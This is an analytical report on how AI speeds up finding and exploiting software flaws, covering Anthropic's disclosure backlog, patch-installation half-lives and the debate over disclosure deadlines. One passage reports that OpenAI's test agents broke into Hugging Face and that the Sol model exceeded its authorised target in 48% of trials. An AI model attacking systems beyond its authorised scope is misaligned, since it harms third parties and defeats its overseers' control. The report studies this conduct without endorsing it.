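Turning a disclosed flaw into a working exploit costs little. GPT-5.5's attempts on ExploitGym cost $34.55 on average, or about $260 per working exploit once failed attempts are included. Shehada and Qian put the cost at about $1,700 for Android phones with normal defences on.

A benchmark gives the model a flaw and a target, but a real attacker also has to find vulnerable machines and avoid detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes somewhat closer to real conditions because its tasks use real software and hardware and don't prescribe an approach. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult group. OpenAI's benchmark results also come from a version of the model without production safeguards. The version OpenAI released to the public in September refuses to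 write exploits.

### Evidence from real attacks

Investigators had seen much less of this in real break-ins by the end of 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and attributes most successful intrusions to human and organisational failures. Two families of malware did query language models while running, to avoid detection, and a password-stealing program looked for AI tools on victims' computers and used them to search for files. None of these examples involved a model turning a patch into an exploit.

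Mandiant's mean time to exploit had been falling since 2018, long before AI models could turn disclosed flaws into attacks, so the fall is not evidence that attackers used AI.

This evidence all predates the models in the table, so it can't show what attackers did with them in 2026. The speed of attacks that year can't show it either. Attackers were installing backdoors on Ivanti gateways within 48 hours of a patch in June, but people were already publishing exploits within two days of disclosure years earlier. Investigators who recover an exploit often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

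In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a test that OpenAI later based on the incident, Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The break-in shows that AI agents can attack a real company's systems, but no criminal directed them, so it is not evidence of how often criminals use such models or how quickly they turn new patches into attacks.

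## What happened when AI reported thousands of flaws at once

AI models can also search code for flaws that nobody has reported yet. In 2026 defenders did this on a large scale and reported flaws much faster than they were patched. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, which used its Mythos Preview model, and later other Claude models, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Many maintainers, the people who review and change a project's code, are volunteers.

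### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. The table compares the figures for 2 November 2026 with those Anthropic gave on 22 May, 164 days earlier.

| Step | Who does the work | 22 May | 2 November | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | AI models | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed | Six outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | The same firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
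| Reported to maintainers | The firms, or Anthropic directly | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged | Maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched upstream | Maintainers | 97 | 629 | 3 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model has found but nobody has checked. An outside firm then tries to reproduce the flaw and rates its severity. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the maintainers. Maintainers acknowledge a report by replying to it, but to patch the flaw they have to write or adapt a fix, test it and release it.

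The firms rejected only about 6% of the candidates they reviewed. The model was less reliable at judging severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, people had checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated high or critical. They agreed with the rating for 62%, found that 28% were real but less serious, and rejected 9%.

Most of the 5,087 reports in the table did not come from the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Only the other 1,862 went through the firms, so as many as 4,147 confirmed flaws may still be waiting for a report. The true number is lower because somebody else had already reported some of them.

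In November, the firms confirmed about 26 flaws a day and maintainers patched 3. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, but faster review alone would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue.

### Would the backlog take four years?

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November and maintainers had kept patching at the same pace, they would have needed 1,374 days, or nearly four years, to finish.

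The counts behind that estimate are uncertain. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by scanning the code, so it probably misses some. Some reports will never lead to a patch. A maintainer may decide that a bug is real but harmless in normal use, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach, and the outside firms still count such bugs as confirmed. Some of the 3,225 reports that the firms didn't review are presumably wrong. The next table uses invented error sizes to show how much these problems could affect the estimate.

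| Assumption | Time to clear the backlog with no new reports |
|---|---|
| The dashboard's figures are right | 3.8 years |
| Maintainers have released twice as many patches as Anthropic counted | 1.6 years |
| A quarter of the unpatched reports need no patch | 2.8 years |
| Both | 1.2 years |

The four-year figure is therefore uncertain, but the backlog grows even in the last row, where about 16 new reports a day need a patch and maintainers release only 6 or 7.

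Duplicate reports probably make the growth look slightly slower than it was. Anthropic found that many of its reports duplicated others and removed them from the November totals, which left three of those totals, including the number of reports, lower than in October. The May total probably still includes some duplicates, so Anthropic has likely reported more than 21 distinct flaws a day since then. The figures also differ in scope, since May's cover only Mythos Preview and November's include other Claude models.

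Following only the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May avoids assuming a constant pace. By 2 November, at least 164 days had passed since each report. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, maintainers had patched at most 39% of them. That maximum would be 49% if a fifth of the May reports were duplicates, and higher still if Anthropic missed many patches. The half-life of a reported flaw, measured from report to upstream patch, was therefore probably more than five months.

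Makers used to do much better with reports from Google's Project Zero. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, makers had fixed 1,629, or 85%, within 90 days, according to figures updated in July 2025 (Project Zero, 2019). Those reports arrived a few at a time, and many went to large companies with paid security staff.

Atkinson, security chief of the US non-profit Center for Internet Security, points out in *Security Stagflation* that under 1% of the flaws Anthropic had discovered by May had a patch. The figure is correct, but it compares patches with all 23,019 candidate flaws, most of which nobody had checked or reported to the maintainers who would have to patch them.

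In May, Anthropic also gave a much more encouraging figure, an average of two weeks to patch a serious bug found by Mythos Preview. That average almost certainly covers only the 75 serious bugs that maintainers had patched by then, out of 530 reported to them.

None of these figures measures whether the patches were installed. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a small library that encrypts connections on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for this flaw that could forge the certificates browsers and other programs use to recognise a genuine website. The dashboard counts the flaw as patched, whether or not the devices that contain the library have received the fix.

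### Why maintainers fell behind

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. A maintainer has to read a bad report before rejecting it, and a convincing one can take hours to disprove.

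The share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November. This was partly because by May most reports had gone to people who asked for them, and some of the November reports were too new to have been answered. But the fall is consistent with maintainers' complaints. Maintainers had also spent time on duplicates that Anthropic later removed from its totals.

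The overload affected the organisations that pay for and catalogue bug reports as well. Atkinson lists several that cut back:

- The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after poor and AI-assisted submissions overwhelmed them. They still accept reports.
- HackerOne, which runs reward programmes, paused new submissions to one that covered open-source software.
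- The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, stopped trying to do so for every flaw in April 2026. It now gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue and to software that is critical or that the federal government uses.

The database's staff had processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and had still fallen behind.

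AI can also draft patches, which should help. Anthropic includes a candidate patch in its reports where it can, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending a large batch. But the maintainer still has much of the work to do, including checking that the patch removes the flaw without breaking something else. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 US government contest for automated systems, the entrants found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted and produced patches for 11. That is a far higher ratio of patches to flaws than Anthropic's, but the contest did not require anyone to get a patch into a working product.

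Maintainers may get more help of this kind. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free service that scans a project's code and sends its maintainers reports with proposed fixes. Projects have to apply, so the reports go to maintainers who asked for them. In June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), they argued that AI now finds flaws faster than the existing disclosure process can handle them. A shared team could take over some of the sorting and coordination, but changing a project's code still requires someone who understands it.

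### Companies that fixed their own code

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, mostly large companies that build or run important software. Anthropic said that after a month they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws between them. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

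The partners' total counts flaws found, and Anthropic published no matching total for flaws fixed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, but some partners have publicly corroborated it. Quartz (2026) reported that Mozilla and the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks both said their usual methods could not have found so many flaws. One Palo Alto release in the spring contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

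In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. By then, many of the original partners were using the model to write patches and to check new code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Companies using Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells for scanning a company's own code, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the tool launched. That is about 100 a day, compared with 3 a day in open-source projects. These companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available and less capable model, so the difference had little to do with the quality of the AI. Anthropic's explanation is that a company can change its own code immediately, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer and go through coordinated disclosure.

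That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose. The 2,100 fixes come from an unknown number of companies, and Anthropic did not say how many flaws the tool found or how serious they were. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim about its own internal systems, but that figure has the same problem, since an "issue" could be as small as a wrong setting.

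A company that fixes code it runs itself can also install the new version. When Cloudflare repairs a flaw on its own servers, for example, its customers don't have to do anything.

Google is the other AI developer with a public record of this kind. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero has so many new findings that any step requiring discussion with the maker is becoming unmanageable, including deciding whether the maker has really fixed a bug.

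### Microsoft's thousand-flaw months

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. On 10 November 2026 it fixed 1,093 flaws, 63 of them critical, after fixing more than 1,400 in October. A year earlier it averaged around 100 a month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many.

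Most of the increase came late in the year. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports more than 5,160 flaws for the year. Subtracting October and November leaves about 2,670 for the first nine months, or roughly 300 a month. The monthly volume therefore tripled on average and then rose about fourfold again.

Microsoft has the staff to write these patches, and its customers now have to install them. Microsoft combines its fixes for each version of Windows into one monthly update, so the customers' work does not grow in proportion to the number of flaws. Installing the update takes as many steps as it did last year, but each update now changes more code and so needs more testing.

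So far, attackers do not seem to have had more Microsoft flaws to use. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws in Microsoft's data up to 30 November, 4.7 times the figure for 2025. The number Microsoft marked as exploited fell from 23 to 21, or from about 2% of the total to 0.4%.

This is good news about zero-days, but it is weak evidence about what happens after a patch. Microsoft's mark mainly reflects what the company knew when it published the flaw. If attackers study the November patches and use one of the flaws in January, the count will not include it, and attackers now have ten times as many patches to study each month as in 2025.

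Across all software, the increase has been much smaller than at Microsoft. Atkinson reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 new CVE records in 2026. By mid-year, new records were running 46% above FIRST's February forecast. Some of this growth came from one organisation clearing a backlog of old flaws that had never received a CVE number.

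FIRST also estimated that only about 7% of the year's flaws were known to be under attack or had more than a 10% predicted chance of exploitation. It concluded that the number of flaws needing urgent patches had barely changed, so companies that choose well which flaws to patch first should not need more staff. That advice depends on predictions based on how attackers behaved in the past, when writing an exploit took more work. It also does little to help maintainers, who have to read a report before they can tell whether the flaw is among the 7%.

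### When 90 days pass without a patch

Under a strict deadline, the finder publishes the flaw on day 90 even if no patch exists. This used to be rare. In more than a decade up to July 2025, Project Zero published 95 of 2,131 flaws (4.5%) without a patch. The threat of publication usually made companies finish their patches on time.

All 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had passed its 90-day deadline by 20 August. At most 629 of them had a known patch in November, which left at least 967 without one. Some of these were duplicates or bugs that the maintainer had decided not to fix, and others had probably received a patch that Anthropic missed. Even so, hundreds of real flaws probably passed the deadline unfixed.

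Anthropic did not publish all the flaws within the 90-day deadline. For *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, checked the programme's public list about three weeks after it opened. Ten flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished, and another 168 were due within a month. In November Anthropic confirmed that serious flaws were still unpublished after the deadline but did not say how many. It plans to publish the reports on its dashboard when the 30-day extension it gave the software's maintainers ends.

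Until then, the list shows a hash for each unpublished finding, which is a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the description is published, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten it. After a report has gone out, the list also shows the severity ratings. The project's name stays hidden until the deadline passes, so a company that uses the software cannot know that it should take precautions.

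Publishing would warn that company, which could then switch off the faulty feature or replace the software. It would also show attackers where to look while no fix is available. With one flaw, the finder can hope that the deadline pushes the maker to fix it before publication. But a volunteer with dozens of open reports can't work faster just because all the deadlines fall in the same month. By allowing 30 extra days, Anthropic avoided publishing hundreds of flaws at once, but it also showed maintainers that the deadline can be extended.

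Project Zero has removed most of the discretion over publication dates. It will still track whether makers fix a flaw, but a fix no longer affects when the flaw is published. The main exceptions are flaws already under attack, flaws already public, and cases where the maker asks for earlier publication. Silvanovich says the team will also continue to make rare exceptions for cases such as Spectre and Meltdown, the 2018 processor flaws.

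Silvanovich also rejects setting deadlines by severity, because a flaw's severity does not change how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic, by contrast, will give serious flaws a shorter deadline than others. Project Zero can use a single deadline because it reports only flaws with a substantial, demonstrated effect. A maintainer with a long and mixed list can at least use the severity ratings to decide where to start, although about a third of the model's "serious" ratings were wrong in May.

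Unless maintainers become much faster, more reports will pass the new, shorter deadlines without a patch. But Anthropic will not apply these deadlines to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from its free scanning service. If it treats other unreviewed reports the same way, the deadlines could exclude a large part of what it sends to maintainers.

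## Estimating how long machines stay exposed

A machine stays exposed until someone writes a patch and someone installs it, so an estimate has to add the two delays. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) presents a simple model of both. The model is a good starting point, but its installation curve implies that nearly every machine eventually gets patched, which measurements contradict.

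### Adding the two delays

In the data Lohn and Jackson used, 78% of flaws already had a patch on the day of disclosure. For the other 22%, they fitted a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe waiting times. It gives the share of these flaws that have a patch $t$ days after disclosure:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/18.2)^{0.57}}$$

The 18.2 is the scale, in days, and the 0.57 is the shape. Because the shape is below 1, an unpatched flaw's daily chance of getting a patch falls as the flaw gets older, whereas a shape of 1 would keep that chance constant. Developers therefore tend to write the patch soon or leave it for a long time. Half of these late patches arrive within about 10 days, but 26% take more than 30 days and 8% take more than 90.

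Other studies roughly agree. *Talos* (2017), a paper on temporary workarounds, found that 33% of patches took more than 30 days, and cites a study of open-source software in which 18% did. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) cites a finding that 92% of flaws have a patch within 30 days of disclosure. Lohn and Jackson's figures give 94%, including patches that were ready on the day of disclosure. In the study of 3,094 flaws mentioned earlier, 26.4% had no patch after 30 days. That figure closely matches the curve for late patches, so it may describe only flaws that were patched late.

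For installation, Lohn and Jackson used an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 days:

$$G(t) = 1 - e^{-t/144}$$

Here 144 is the average installation time in days.

A machine can be fixed by day 30 in many ways. The patch might appear on day 10, which leaves the owner 20 days to install it, or on day 25, which leaves 5. The total probability comes from taking each possible patch day, multiplying the chance that the patch appears then by the chance that the owner installs it in the time left, and adding up the results:

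$$P(t) = \int_0^t f(s)\,G(t-s)\,ds$$

In this formula, $f(s)$ is the density of the patch-writing delay, meaning the chance per day that the patch appears on day $s$.

The formula printed in the paper uses the cumulative curve $F$ instead of the density $f$. It therefore counts each patch again on every day after its release and gives a result above 200 for one year, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula. Lohn and Jackson report that the share of machines that are unpatched and open to an existing exploit peaks at 41% on day 55 and falls to 8.5% after a year. The correct formula, combined with their curve for exploit writing, reproduces both numbers.

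Their curves imply the following shares of machines still unfixed.

| Days after disclosure | Patch ready at disclosure | Patch written later | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81% | 90% | 83% |
| 90 | 54% | 64% | 56% |
| 180 | 29% | 36% | 30% |
| 365 | 8% | 11% | 9% |

A late patch takes a median of about 10 days to write and 100 to install. The median total is 130 days rather than 110 because medians, unlike means, can't simply be added. The mean total is 173 days, with 29 for writing the patch and 144 for installing it.

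When software passes through several suppliers, each one adds to the delay in fixing it. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) studied Maven, a large collection of Java packages that often depend on other packages. Packages took about the same time to release a fixed version at each level of dependency, so the total delay grew with the number of levels. The 181 days that Shehada and Qian measured for Pixel phones also include several handovers between suppliers.

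The 100-day half-life is the weakest number in the model. Lohn and Jackson took it from the 2015 study of Windows programs by Nappa and colleagues, but that study found a half-life of 45 days for the median flaw. With a 45-day half-life, 25% of machines would still be vulnerable 90 days after a patch came out, instead of 54%. Lohn and Jackson also point out that the data did not separate the time spent writing patches from the time spent installing them, so their total counts some of the writing time twice.

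### Why one half-life is not enough

Changing the half-life cannot make an exponential curve fit the data, because the curve has the wrong shape. Cyentia measured a half-life of 36 days for flaws on Microsoft systems. A year is about ten half-lives, so an exponential curve predicts that 0.1% of the flaws would still be open by then, but Cyentia found that about 15% were.

Exponential curves also underestimate long delays in other data. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites records from almost 300 companies that fixed half of their flaws within 100 days. On an exponential curve they would have fixed 75% within 200 days, but it took them 392. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) studied how long developers took to fix more than 4,000 bugs in open-source projects and found that exponential curves consistently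 underestimated the longest delays.

Machines that are easy to patch tend to be fixed early, so those still vulnerable after a year are mostly the difficult ones. An exponential curve misses this because it assumes that a machine still vulnerable after a year is as likely to be fixed the next day as it was on the first day. Cyentia distinguishes fast, automatic patching, as on a current version of Windows, from slower patching, where somebody has to test the patch and weigh the risk. Some machines, such as routers past end of life, never get a patch.

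A mixture model gives each group its own curve and adds them:

$$S(t) = a \cdot 2^{-t/h_a} + b \cdot 2^{-t/h_b} + c$$

$S(t)$ is the share of machines still unfixed at time $t$. The fast machines make up a share $a$ and have a half-life of $h_a$, the slow ones make up $b$ with a half-life of $h_b$, and $c$ is the share that nobody ever fixes. The shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ add up to 1.

Qualys' figures for attacked flaws in 2025 are a useful test because they cover five points in time. A mixture in which 63% of machines are fixed quickly (half-life of 7 days), 29% are fixed slowly (half-life of 75 days) and 8% are never fixed fits them well.

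| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Measured by Qualys | Mixture | One exponential, half-life 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.1% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| 28 | 35.0% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 20.5% | 3.0% |
| 182 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0.1% |
| 364 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% |

The close fit is weak evidence for the mixture, which has four adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five data points. Many curves of this general shape would fit about as well. The mixture also starts at 100% on day 0, although owners had already closed about 14% of the cases by then. The 8% is uncertain too, because Qualys could not follow the newest cases for a full year. The evidence against the single exponential is much stronger, since it is wrong by a factor of seven by day 91.

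### A worked example

Suppose a new flaw affects a mixed population of machines: 70% are fixed quickly, with the 36-day half-life of Microsoft systems; 20% are fixed slowly, with the 369-day half-life of network equipment; and 10% are never fixed. The half-lives are measured, but the shares are assumed, since no study has measured them for the world's machines as a whole.

| Days after the patch | Fast machines unfixed | Slow machines unfixed | Never fixed | Total unfixed |
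|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| 30 | 39% | 19% | 10% | 68% |
| 90 | 12% | 17% | 10% | 39% |
| 180 | 2% | 14% | 10% | 26% |
| 365 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The total number of vulnerable machines falls by half in about 60 days. The remaining half stay vulnerable far longer, and hardly any of those still vulnerable after six months are ordinary computers.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shares, as the next table shows.

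| Assumption | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% fast, 20% slow, 10% never fixed | 39% | 26% | 20% |
| 85% fast, 10% slow, 5% never fixed | 28% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% fast, 30% slow, 20% never fixed | 54% | 43% | 35% |
| First row, but fast machines have a 7-day half-life | 27% | 24% | 20% |
| First row, but slow machines have a 185-day half-life | 37% | 22% | 15% |

Patching the fast machines five times faster helps a lot in the first three months but makes no visible difference after a year. Halving the half-life of the slow machines helps little in those first months and a lot after a year. Which improvement matters more depends on when attackers are likely to strike.

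The measured 36-day half-life is probably a little too long for the fast group, because it covers all Microsoft systems, including the 15% of flaws still open after a year. If those flaws were never going to be fixed, the half-life of the rest would be about 28 days. The estimate assumes that the patch exists on day 0. If the patch comes later, the writing delay must be added using the formula above.

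The choice of curve also affects models of when to release an AI system. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the share of protected machines rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. A straight line from zero that passes 50% on day 60, as the worked example does, would reach 100% on day 120, when a third of machines in the worked example are still vulnerable. Assuming a straight line leaves out this long tail and so makes waiting look more effective than it is.

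### When patches arrive faster than staff can install them

All of these curves assume that people keep patching at the same pace however many patches arrive, and in 2026 far more arrived. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Greig (2026), *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

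When patches arrive faster than a company can install them, each new patch waits longer. Suppose the company's staff can install 100 patches a month and 90 arrive, so they keep up. If arrivals then double to 180 a month, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 480 after six months. If the staff install patches in the order they arrive, a new patch then waits 4.8 months before anybody starts on it. A half-life of 36 days would become about 180 days, even though the staff still install 100 patches a month.

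The backlog would also outlast the surge. If arrivals fell back to 90 a month, the staff could install only 10 more patches a month than arrived, so clearing the backlog would take four years. Contractors installing another 50 a month would cut that to eight months. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

The company can put urgent patches first, which protects it from the worst flaws but makes everything else wait longer. If a tenth of the patches are urgent, the staff install those 18 immediately each month and can install only 82 of the other 162. The backlog still grows by 80 a month, and an ordinary patch that arrives after six months will wait almost six more.

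Overloaded teams also get worse at choosing which flaws to fix first. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a team that sorts flaws less accurately once more arrive than it can assess, so that dangerous ones get stuck behind minor ones. In a simulation of 260 connected systems with flaws arriving at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity reduced break-ins more than dividing the network into separate zones did. The paper's summary suggests that zones can work better in such networks, but the published results for this test show the reverse. All the inputs are invented, so both results are weak evidence about any real company.

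How much overload lengthens repairs depends on whether a company's capacity is fixed or grows with its workload. An exponential curve assumes that staff fix a constant share of the open flaws, so twice as many flaws would lead to twice as many repairs and the half-life would stay the same. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* gives this some support, as it found that a typical organisation can fix about one in ten of its flaws, whatever its size. But large companies have had years to hire their extra staff, so it doesn't follow that a company could fix twice as many flaws when the number doubles within eight months.

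Etcibasi and colleagues have data on a logistics company's security tickets between 2019 and 2025. The number of staff fell from about 120 to 103, and the number of tickets they resolved fell from 33 a day to 15. The number of incidents also fell, from around 200 a week to around 100, so the staff may have resolved fewer tickets because they had less to do. The drop in resolved tickets is therefore not clear evidence of a drop in capacity, because a team's output shows its capacity only when it always has work waiting.

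The queue example probably exaggerates the effect for most companies, because a company runs only some of the affected software, many fixes come bundled in one update, and machines that update themselves need little staff time. If overload doubled only the half-life of the slow machines in the worked example, the share still vulnerable would rise from 39% to 41% at day 90 and from 20% to 24% after a year. If it doubled both half-lives, the share at day 90 would be 58%.

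Urgent work has increased too, which weakens the argument by FIRST, the association of response teams, that the number of urgent patches has barely changed. Greig reports that attackers used 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Rushing patches also carries risks. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration within about a week, and press reports linked them to hurried patching. Bad patches also add work, because staff have to undo them and install corrected ones.

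Doubling the time a machine stays exposed may also more than double the danger. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which attackers already using a flaw draw in others, so their number can keep growing as long as the flaw stays open.

### Estimates by type of equipment

The table brings together the measurements from earlier sections. Where no study measured the figure directly, it gives an inference.

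| Equipment | Half fixed after | Unfixed after a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 15 days | Under 10% | Measured, but published in 2015 |
| Company machines, flaw under attack | 2–3 weeks | 5–9% | Measured by Qualys |
| Company Windows computers, any flaw | 36 days | About 15% | Measured by Cyentia, mostly in 2020 |
| Company machines, any flaw | 1–5 months | 16–25% | Measured in several older studies |
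| iPhones | At most 7–12 weeks | Under 10% | Inferred from the spread of new iOS versions |
| Pixel phones, Linux kernel flaw | More than 6 months | Unknown | Half measured, half inferred |
| Firewalls and VPN gateways, flaw under attack | 1–12 months | Up to 46% | Inferred from figures for whole organisations |
| Company network equipment, any flaw | 369 days | About 50% | Measured by Cyentia |
| Industrial controllers on the internet | At least 4 months | At least 11%, perhaps half | Inferred |
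| Home routers still under support | Possibly never | More than two-thirds | Inferred from makers' firmware |
| Devices past end of life | Never | Nearly all | Inferred |

The rows measure time from different starting points. Qualys counts from CISA's listing, the Pixel figure starts at the upstream patch, and the iPhone figure starts at the release of a new version. Differences of a few weeks between rows therefore mean little, but the difference between a browser and a router is far too large for the starting points to explain.

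Estimates for ordinary flaws on company machines vary widely, partly because summaries of the same research give different figures. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* found that half of all flaws took at least 90 days to fix and that 18% were still open after a year. Empirical Security cites a half-life of 159 days from the same volume. The figures may differ because one pools all the flaws and the other averages across companies, but neither summary explains the difference. The shortest half-life, about a month, covers only machines in active use.

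The 181-day median for Pixel phones leaves out cases still unfixed and the time owners take to install the firmware, so the true half-life is longer. The data end too soon to show what share stays unfixed after a year.

The firewall range is inferred from Verizon's 2025 report. Organisations did not finish fixing 46% of the attacked flaws, so the median repair time for all the flaws must be longer than the 32 days reported for finished repairs. Individual firewalls are probably fixed sooner than these figures suggest, because the figures count a flaw as fixed only once an organisation has fixed every affected device.

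Fewer than 30% of industrial controllers had a patched version after 60 days, which is the only measurement of how fast they are patched. If a constant share of the remaining vulnerable controllers were patched each day, the half-life would be at least 117 days, and at least 11% would still be vulnerable after a year. That share would be higher if patching slowed over time. About half of the Siemens controllers that Rodda and Mavroudis could check were unpatched.

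Vulnerabilities in home routers may have no half-life, because Chen and colleagues found that makers had replaced the vulnerable component in only about a third of cases. Counting backported fixes, which a version check misses, would raise the share fixed. Oser and colleagues similarly found no patches for just over half of the camera models in their data.

### Faster installation or faster patch writing?

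Lohn and Jackson concluded that installing patches faster would reduce exposure more than writing them faster. In their model, patches take much less time to write than to install, and for most flaws the patch is ready before disclosure. They also found that writing exploits much faster would sharply increase exposure, but that installing patches faster would reduce it even if exploits appeared instantly.

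That conclusion holds only if patches are written quickly. For the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 2026, the half-life from report to upstream patch was probably more than five months. The table compares Lohn and Jackson's curve for late patches with an assumed case in which patch writing has a half-life of 150 days. Both use Lohn and Jackson's 100-day half-life for installation.

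| Machines unfixed at day 90 | Lohn and Jackson's writing times | Writing half-life of 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 64% | 91% |
| Writing five times faster | 56% | 71% |
| Installation five times faster | 19% | 75% |

With Lohn and Jackson's patch-writing times, installing patches faster helps far more than writing them faster. If patches are slow to write, the two improvements help about equally, because owners cannot install a patch that nobody has written.

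But the two columns describe different dangers. In Lohn and Jackson's case, the flaw is public from day 0, and attackers can use it while developers are still writing the patch. A flaw that Anthropic reports privately starts out secret, so a slow patch does harm only if attackers find the flaw themselves or the disclosure deadline passes before the patch is ready. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that installation is also hard to speed up, because many owners fear that an update will disrupt their work.

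## Whether finding flaws first leaves fewer for attackers

Fixing a flaw early hinders attackers only if they would otherwise have found it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and every capable searcher finds the same 20. Defenders who start first can fix those 20, and attackers with an equal model will then find nothing. If the program has 10,000 flaws and each searcher finds a different 20, the same work barely reduces what attackers can find. It may even help them, because each patch reveals a flaw that will remain unfixed on many machines for months.

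### Does finding flaws pay?

The debate goes back to Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, who compared two choices open to somebody who is the first to find a flaw. Reporting it leads to a patch, and attackers then use the flaw against machines without the patch, at a cost of $C_{pub}$. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case the attacker uses it in secret for a while, at a cost of $C_{priv}$, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow anyway. If $p$ is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting reduces the expected damage only when

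$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

Secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as public ones if $p$ is 10%, and more than 1.5 times as much if $p$ is 40%.

To estimate $p$, Rescorla looked for signs that searchers were using up the supply of flaws. Reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no reliable decline as the products aged. The supply therefore seemed so large that two people would rarely find the same flaw. A critic objected that people often find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed in 2004 that how often that happens was an open question.

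The inequality is still useful, but $C_{pub}$ varies widely between products. It is close to zero for a flaw that a company fixes on its own servers, small for a browser that updates itself, and high for a discontinued router. AI raises both sides of the inequality, because $p$ increases as more people search for flaws with capable models, and $C_{pub}$ increases as exploits take less effort to build from patches.

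### Fewer reports or fewer flaws?

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found better evidence that the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks. They traced 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the reports implied that searchers had found about 68% of the old flaws, which would leave around 40. But progress was slow, and finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years.

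Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking. If half as many people had searched in the second half of the period, reports would also have fallen.

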